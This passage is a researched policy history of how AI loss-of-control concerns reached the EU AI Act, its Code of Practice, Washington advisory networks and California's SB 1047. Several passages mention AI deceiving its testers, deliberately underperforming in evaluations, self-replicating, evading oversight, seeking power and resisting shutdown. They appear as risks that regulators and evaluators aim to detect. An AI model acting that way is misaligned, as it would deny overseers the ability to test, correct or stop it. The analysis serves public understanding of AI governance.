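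By July 2023, after the extinction statement, the institute was more open about its reasons. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) began with the warnings of AI pioneers and wrote that models might cause harm through "technical alignment failures" as well as misuse. They wanted the law to cover systems that act in the world or plan over long periods, not just chatbots like ChatGPT.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI because of the harm it was already doing. Timnit Gebru and six colleagues led the institute's April 2023 brief, which more than 50 organisations and individuals joined. They argued that companies further down the supply chain cannot fix problems introduced when a model was trained, and that developers should not escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. They also warned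 against narrow tests that would turn regulation into box-ticking. Gebru had criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter weeks earlier.

The two institutes could want the same rule because both kinds of harm can begin in training. A bias that a model picks up from its data can pass into every product built on it. A model that learns to deceive its testers is about as dangerous in a school as in a bank. Regulating only the finished product would not easily fix either problem.

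### What the companies wanted

The companies argued that the law should regulate uses of AI. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that rules should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that a campaign group obtained for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. That month, the two members leading Parliament's work on the bill proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month that year. Of the 277 meetings they reported in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings, 84 with industry and one with academics.

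Parliament dropped the high-risk proposal and instead wrote a separate Article 28b for "foundation models" in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Their makers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Corporate Europe Observatory says the lobbying led Parliament to drop the high-risk proposal, which is plausible given the timing, but some members on the right separately objected that the proposal would cover many harmless uses.

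In May, Sam Altman signed the extinction statement and warned that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete Parliament's references to independent experts. The American government suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

### Seven weeks in autumn 2023

Negotiators for Parliament, the member states and the Commission spent the autumn trying to merge the two approaches. On 17 October, Spain's presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a note, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It proposed basic transparency duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for "very capable" models, meaning those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and that people might not yet fully understand. Spain's examples of systemic risk were danger to life or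 public health and massive disinformation. They did not include loss of control, although the note mentioned Britain's plan for international safety testing.

Companies disagreed about this top tier. Microsoft wanted the law to cover only the most capable models. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier, which it compared to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for the models. In a joint paper, they asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of "untested norms", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act Update* (2023). Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from the countries' own AI companies. France had hopes for Mistral, a start-up of about eighteen people that had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, and Germany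 for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, had argued that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting, and the three countries still opposed Spain's compromise just before the ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

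The three governments argued on principle that AI is dangerous only in particular uses, which the Act already covered. This argument suits hiring software, but it is weak for a model that would help any user design a weapon, or that evades its overseers, because regulators cannot single out one use to regulate. The governments' worry about costs was easier to address, since negotiators could reserve the heavier duties for models much larger than any Mistral had built.

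On 28 November, Spain circulated a narrower text in a second Council of the EU note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). By 6 December, negotiators had another draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The table compares the rules for the top tier in the three texts.

| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds | Training computation of the best models expected in 2024–25, with no figure | 10²⁶ operations; 10,000 business users | 10²⁵ operations |
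| Testing | Outside testers approved by a new AI Office, and independent audits | The company evaluates its own model | The company evaluates its own model and tries to make it misbehave |
| Sources of risk to assess | Not specified | Sale and use | Development, sale and use |
| Examples of systemic risk | Life, public health, disinformation | National security, public policy, public health | Many more, including loss of control |

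The companies had defeated a general requirement for outside testing, and it never returned. On other points, the last draft was tougher than the one before it. It added the word "development", which matters for the risk argument because a model could deceive its makers or copy itself before anyone sold it. But someone could also steal a model before its release, so this change alone does not show that the drafters were thinking about loss of control.

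Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, after what *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes as a 36-hour marathon. The deal included binding rules on foundation models, although Corporate Europe Observatory had written in the preceding weeks that technology companies had largely prevented such rules. France, Germany and Italy got the codes of practice they wanted, but as a way of complying with the binding rules.

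### Fourteen words from Bletchley

The new examples in the 6 December draft became Recital 110 of the Act, in the explanatory part that precedes the binding articles. According to the text in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, "international approaches" had identified a need to pay attention to several risks. The list begins with these words:

"potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"

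The same fourteen words appear in the same order in the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published on 1 November 2023. Two committees would not arrive at such a clumsy phrase independently, so the words came from the summit. The 28 November text had no recital of this kind, so the phrase probably entered the negotiation between then and 6 December, about a month after the summit. A European official may have copied it from the published Declaration or from a draft, since the EU had taken part in the summit.

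The wording was also convenient because France, Germany and Italy had all accepted it at Bletchley and would have struggled to call it extreme five weeks later. Nobody has published an account of who inserted it or why, but exhausted negotiators have an obvious reason to reuse language that everyone has already approved.

The definition of a top-tier model may also have come from the summit. In October, Spain wrote of capabilities that "go beyond" the state of the art. By 28 November, the definition covered capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, the phrase the Declaration uses to describe frontier AI. Three shared words are much weaker evidence than fourteen, and a drafter could have chosen them simply to include the leading models.

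Most of the rest of the list has different origins. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) reports that in July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary promises to President Biden. They agreed to test for ways their systems could lower barriers to making weapons, help hackers, control physical equipment or "self-replicate", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). On 30 October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code for AI developers. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* quotes the code's warning about models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", and Recital 110 contains exactly that wording.

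The recital contains a copying error. The companies had promised to examine "the ways in which systems can aid vulnerability discovery", but the EU's version omits "which" and reads "the ways in vulnerability discovery". The error was already in the text on 6 December and remained in the published law. Part of the EU's list of dangers thus came from promises made by the companies that were lobbying against the EU's rules.

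The match proves that wording about loss of control passed from the summit into the law, but not that fear of losing control produced the rules. On 17 October, two weeks before Bletchley, Spain had proposed a top tier, a trigger based on computation and a duty to assess systemic risk, without mentioning loss of control. Seventeen months before that, France had added general-purpose systems to the bill to help firms further down the supply chain. If negotiators had deleted the fourteen words about loss of control, the Act would still contain nearly all the same duties.

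The recital also shows only weak acceptance of the concern, because lawmakers credited it to "international approaches". By writing that others had "identified" a need, rather than "claimed" one, lawmakers seem to have conceded that the need exists, but they conceded only that the risk deserves attention. Like the Declaration, the recital describes a problem of control but not a machine that surpasses people.

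### How the rules work

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means that one failure could bring down the whole system, as nearly happened in 2008. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) shows that the AI Act stretches the term to cover harm to society at large as well as failures that spread from one part of a system to another. Under the Act, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread widely. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The 6 December draft had required both reach and harm, but under the Act a dangerous model with few users can qualify.

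A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns them from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. The largest model Meta released in July 2024 had roughly 400 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which required about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in the November draft and in Biden's executive order. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations,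 so lowering the threshold tenfold probably brought in a model already on sale.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. Spain acknowledged this in October, when it wrote that nobody yet had tools to predict or measure what such models could do. Better training methods can also make a model more capable without more computation. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it as posing systemic risks, for instance after an alert from a panel of scientists. A company whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model does not pose such risks.

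All makers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, a company must also:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will
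- evaluate the model, including by deliberately provoking it to misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

Carey objects that the term "systemic risk" stands in for regulators' uncertainty about what these models might do, and that the law lets companies decide much of what the term means. He also thinks that sorting models into two classes abandons the principle that duties should rise in proportion to risk. This second objection is weaker, since how much a company has to do to reduce a risk can still depend on how serious the risk is. But the vagueness is a problem, because a company that dislikes a vague duty can interpret it narrowly, and a non-binding recital would do little to stop it.

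### Loss of control in the 2025 Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, makes the duty much more specific. Independent experts drafted it after consulting nearly a thousand participants, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their working groups. The Code's safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, names four risks that a company must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

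The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, self-improvement, evading oversight and seeking power. This is far closer to Bostrom's argument than the fourteen words in the Bletchley Declaration were. The Code treats the dangerous tendencies of Bostrom's hypothetical pi-calculating AI as things to look for in a commercial product.

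A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much of each risk it would accept, test its model against those limits, and hold back if the risk is too high. It must also report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its testers have to guard against a model that deliberately performs badly to seem less capable, a version of what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, though they may not know how to detect such deception. The company still sets its own limits, as it did under the Seoul promises, but the Commission can now challenge them.

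Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is legally binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, up to the same limits as for high-risk systems. The duty to deal with systemic risk meets the test for a binding rule, and it took effect 133 months after *Superintelligence* appeared. Loss of control is part of that duty only by interpretation, since the binding articles do not name it. But a company would find it hard to argue that the risk falls outside the law, because both the recital and the Code the Commission approved include it.

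OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it is meeting the same duties.

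## Who carried the risk arguments into government?

A few months before it released the extinction statement of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was also paying for research at several Washington think tanks and for the salaries of advisers in Congress. Many people in this network belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The most detailed account of the network is a Politico article by Bordelon (2023), *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

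### An epistemic community

Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community. Peter Haas, who popularized the term in 1992, meant a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Officials turn to such networks when a question is too technical for them to judge. The term is not an insult, since Haas also applied it to the scientists who warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer.

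Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, a Princeton University centre, applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in 2024. Their qualitative study describes how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge, but does not count its members or measure their effect on laws. The centre's summary lists the four "core sites" they examined: online community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

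These activities support one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, get career advice from people who share its concerns, join an AI company, and post ideas on a forum where the next student finds them. Prizes draw in people who would not otherwise work on the community's questions. Forecasts express beliefs as numbers that officials can quote. In 2016, the White House quoted a survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which AI researchers answered questions that Bostrom had helped choose.

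Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) had merged into one community. They expected this community to keep influencing how the world discusses AI, because its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) how the study began. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors used its grants to buy out a semester's teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but by 2024 she thought the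 community was bigger than ever.

The community existed well before Bankman-Fried began funding it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the development of general AI. The institute turned to the dangers of general AI in 2005. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. People who feared superintelligence had helped finance a company trying to build general AI, long before either group had much to do with governments.

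In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) objects that the community has no clear boundary and is too international and interdisciplinary to dismiss as a clique. One of his examples of its breadth is Luciano Floridi, who reportedly fought the long-term passage in the EU's guidelines. A definition that includes Floridi covers almost anyone who worries about AI. Frazier's stronger point is that the pause letter did nothing to slow AI development, and that by May 2024 it was still unclear whether the community could win popular support.

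### What the donors paid for

These are the main grants by Open Philanthropy for which Bordelon gives amounts.

| Recipient | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University, before its launch in 2019 | $55 million | Setting up the think tank |
| CSET, 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
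| Horizon fellowships, 2022 | Nearly $3 million | The first group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety, late 2022 | $5.2 million | Purpose not given |
| RAND, April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on potential risks from advanced AI |
| RAND, May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |

The total is about $151 million, but much less went towards arguments about AI risk. CSET received almost two-thirds of the total and studies many questions about technology and national security. A spokesperson told Politico that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI was already causing. RAND's biosecurity grant overlaps with AI risk only where AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

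Open Philanthropy also gave grants to the Center for a New American Security, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later advocated licences for advanced AI. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that several more AI think tanks had opened in Washington by October 2023, most of them with links to effective altruism.

The Future of Life Institute relied on other donors. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens worth more than $600 million on paper, about four times the total in the table.

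### How the Horizon fellowships worked

A 1970 American law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows non-profits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service used it to supply experts on AI and biosecurity. Horizon's founders began in 2022 as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then set up their own organisation. An office that took a Horizon fellow got a specialist without paying for one, at a time when very few congressional staff understood the technology. Both supporters and critics told Bordelon that this shortage explained much of the network's growth.

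By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators whom the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen to lead his work on AI legislation. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that develop advanced AI. That fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees most involved in AI.

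According to an Open Philanthropy web page, fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress about technology. Photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives that September. But Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law supporting chip manufacturing and science.

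Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, direct them to particular offices, or pursue particular policies. But Open Philanthropy wrote in its August 2022 description of the programme that it would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without a test of belief, such a preference can make a group of fellows unrepresentative, especially if people who already care about catastrophic risk are the most likely to apply.

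Fortune's summary of Politico's findings said Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" is too strong, since Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website. Still, a senator's constituents would have had to follow several links to connect a staff member with Moskovitz. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide those connections and wanted full disclosure.

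The size of the programme is also uncertain. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but gave no source. Open Philanthropy confirmed only the initial grant of about $3 million and would not say how much it had added.

### Three careers

Jason Matheny had worked at Bostrom's Oxford institute before he ran IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, from 2015 to 2018, so someone familiar with Bostrom's argument was already leading a federal agency when the White House set that argument aside in October 2016. Matheny then became CSET's founding director, oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and left to run RAND. He could spend the two 2023 grants to RAND in the table at his discretion. In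 September 2023 he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. He also urged Congress to adopt licensing, in testimony to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*.

Jeff Alstott worked with Matheny in the White House and followed him to RAND. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and that it was not a RAND report. He also asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the proposal was unfinished. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

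The email is unusually good evidence of how the argument spread, because it has a date, a policy and a rough number of recipients. It doesn't show that the argument led anyone to change a bill. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a licensing framework that September, but Sam Altman had publicly asked Congress for licences in May, so the senators could have got the idea from him. Romney's remark suggests he was frightened before Alstott spoke.

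Paul Christiano went most directly from safety research to a public body. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, worked on alignment at OpenAI, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design tests for the kinds of models that had worried him for years.

Experts on AI ethics also entered government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and one of the network's sharpest critics, co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles on subjects such as discrimination and privacy. But no donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy was placing ethics experts in Senate offices.

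### The critics' case

Critics argued that the network made a contested belief look settled. A senator might hear about extinction risk from a fellow in the office and from RAND and CSET witnesses, then read about it in a report from the Center for a New American Security. One donor had supported all four sources, though they would seem independent to the senator. Venkatasubramanian called it a playbook of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding".

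A standard formula from statistics shows what the senator loses. Suppose that *n* advisers are equally reliable and that their errors have a correlation of *r*, so that *r* is 0 if they go wrong independently and 1 if they always go wrong together. Averaging their opinions is then worth as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With four advisers and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.6. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but a donor can produce one without bribing or persuading anyone, by funding only people who already agree with each other. So assurances from RAND and CSET that donors did not influence their conclusions, even if true, don't fully answer the objection. A better answer is that the senators could and did call other witnesses. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who thought the focus on speculative harms was "almost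 like a caricature" of reality, attended the same closed Senate meeting as the two fellows.

Other advisers were available, but they had less money. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, and Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji considered this alliance far less organised than its rivals. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a sceptic of the risk argument called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

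The critics also charged that the argument suited the leading AI companies. Raji expected licensing to entrench the few firms that could cope with it. The network had financial and personal ties to two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Luke Muehlhauser, who had written the AI risk timeline, now ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy and sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president.

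Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not work on issues their funders had an interest in. Moskovitz replied that he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety and would give any returns to charity. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that it also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that it received no shares in return for its OpenAI grant. He added that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems.

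Levine is right about a start-up that is content to stay small, but one that wants to compete with OpenAI must eventually build a frontier model, and would then need a licence that OpenAI would already have. The companies' disagreement over licensing is stronger evidence against the charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

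OpenAI did at least use the language of safety more than that of ethics. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles published on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" seven times. This fits the critics' view that companies favour language that has little to do with justice. But OpenAI also uses "safety" to refer to protecting children and refusing dangerous requests, so the count does not show that it was promoting fear of extinction.

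The most serious accusation was that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. *Nature* made it in a 2023 editorial that, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Venkatasubramanian gave the most concrete reason to expect this to happen in Congress. He argued that legislators lose interest in technology quickly, so people who want a law may get only one chance. If Congress used that chance on licences for hypothetical superintelligences, it might do nothing about biased hiring software for years.

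RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is true of analysts, who can write a separate report on each, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators.

### Did extinction talk crowd out present harms?

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across subjects. Participants then rated how capable AI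 was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the differences.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024: 3,000 Americans | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
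| May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June 2024: 4,800 Americans | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A small *P* means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four of the tests would be expected to give a *P* below the usual threshold of 0.05, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *P* values for the number of tests.

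Six of the seven differences are the opposite of what the critics would predict, though only the first is statistically significant. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which only just missed significance. That fall is some evidence for the critics' view, but perceived impact rose slightly in June, when many more participants answered the same question. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they still rated immediate harms as the more likely danger.

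This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. The nearer harms may even worry people more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The critics argued that attention is scarce, however, and the ratings above did not require participants to choose between dangers. A participant could give every danger a ten, but a senator with one afternoon for a hearing has to leave something out. Reading five headlines is also a weak substitute for working in the same office as an adviser for a year. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

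Conference papers are one measure of how researchers divide their limited time between AI safety and AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. Safety grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when its share rose from 1.5% to 4.0%.

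Silva describes this as safety overshadowing ethics, and safety did overtake ethics in 2025. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size, so it is hard to argue that safety crowded ethics out. The ethics share did fall to 4.2% at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, which gives the critics some support. Nobody can tell from these counts whether ethics would have grown faster if safety had not grown.

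The safety papers are also a poor measure of talk about extinction. Nearly three-quarters of them are about understanding models' internal workings, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 are mainly about deception by AI, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems that may be uncooperative. A company selling a chatbot needs much of the research in the remaining papers whether or not it fears superintelligence.

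Silva's findings about content support the critics more than the totals do. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract names Black communities. Part of this difference comes from Silva's definitions, which classify most research on social bias as ethics. Still, the new safety research evidently included little work on the harms that ProPublica had reported in Broward County.

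The comparison depends heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found nearly equal numbers on safety (2,874) and ethics (2,959), with 609 mixed. Their broader definition of safety included most work on making AI reliable. When Silva reclassified 1,882 of their safety papers, only 27% still counted as safety.

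Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. This suggests that safety did not grow mainly by taking researchers away from ethics, although co-author counts cannot show who switched fields. Half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the division is less strict than the 83% figure suggests.

The experiments measured the opinions of paid volunteers, and the counts measured what researchers published. None of this research observed officials. A direct test of the critics' claim would compare hearings, bills and staff time in Senate offices with a Horizon fellow to those in similar offices without one. It would also have to account for the likelihood that senators already worried about catastrophe were more eager to take a fellow.

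Government documents are only a rough substitute. Campos and Schiff note that official AI strategies very often have large sections on ethics. Biden's 2023 executive order was mostly about present concerns, even though attention to extinction was then near its height. But the work promised at Bletchley was nearly all on frontier AI. Neither side got the one chance that Venkatasubramanian feared Congress would waste. By the end of 2024, Congress had passed neither a licensing system for advanced AI nor a general law against discrimination by algorithms.

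## How much of the original arguments survived, and did the uptake last?

By the end of 2024, governments had written about AI that escapes human control, but none had accepted that extinction was the likely result, and none had restricted building a superintelligence. California's legislature came closest to a strict rule in August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill a month later. The Trump administration has since undone or renamed most of Biden's measures, while Britain and the EU have kept more of theirs. In November 2026, the British prime minister and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal both described the danger more fully than governments had at the Bletchley summit.

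### What officials kept and what they left out

Bostrom's argument is a series of connected steps, and officials took them up separately. The table shows the official text that came closest to each step by the end of 2024.

| Step in the argument | Closest official text |
|---|---|
| AI surpasses people in every field | Britain's 2021 strategy takes the possibility of AGI seriously |
| Its goals differ from those people intended | The Bletchley Declaration warns of problems of "alignment with human intent" |
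| It gathers resources and resists correction | A Chinese safety framework lists AI that seeks power and tries to seize control |
| It hides its aims until it can win | Biden's executive order covers models that evade control through deception |
| Extinction is the likely result unless people solve the control problem first | None that a government stated as its own view |
| Nobody should build a superintelligence before then | None |

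China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published the safety framework in September 2024. Its list of future risks includes AI that acquires outside resources and copies itself, which is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. But the framework is only guidance, and the same list includes machines becoming self-aware. Soares had tried in 2016 to correct the misunderstanding that AI risk depends on self-awareness.

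No government presented the steps as one connected argument. The Bletchley Declaration warns that control might fail, but does not explain why a machine might resist correction or why good test results might be misleading.

Governments took up misuse much more readily than loss of control, although Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on misuse. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration both list it first of the two. States already have police, spies and treaties to deal with misuse, and researchers can use an uplift study to find out fairly quickly whether a model helps a novice do harm. If a model escapes control, there may be no culprit to arrest, and the risk may be harder to test for.

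The missing steps matter most for policy. Bostrom thought existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome if people built a superintelligence before they knew how to control it. British officials called complete loss of control most unlikely when they launched their institute. Someone who expects a rare accident will fund tests and emergency plans, while someone who expects disaster by default will want to delay superintelligence until the control problem is solved. Bostrom wanted it solved first, though he did not propose a ban. By 2024, the nearest thing to a limit was a promise 16 companies made in Seoul, which let each company set its own.

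### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement. That one-sentence statement left out policy, but by 2024 the group was campaigning for a detailed bill.

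The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported, and that took more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order. The developer of such a model would have had to:

- make sure, before training began, that it could promptly shut the model down completely, a requirement that Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes
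- write a safety plan and protect the model against theft
- test whether the model could cause or help to cause "critical harm", and not release it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue.

"Critical harms" included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. That clause applies even when nobody is misusing the model.

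SB 1047 still fell well short of Bostrom's argument. It did not mention superintelligence or limit what a model could do. The shutdown control it would have required also helps least in the case he feared most, a machine with reason to resist being switched off. But a developer that had to prove it could stop its model would at least have had to think about how a shutdown might fail.

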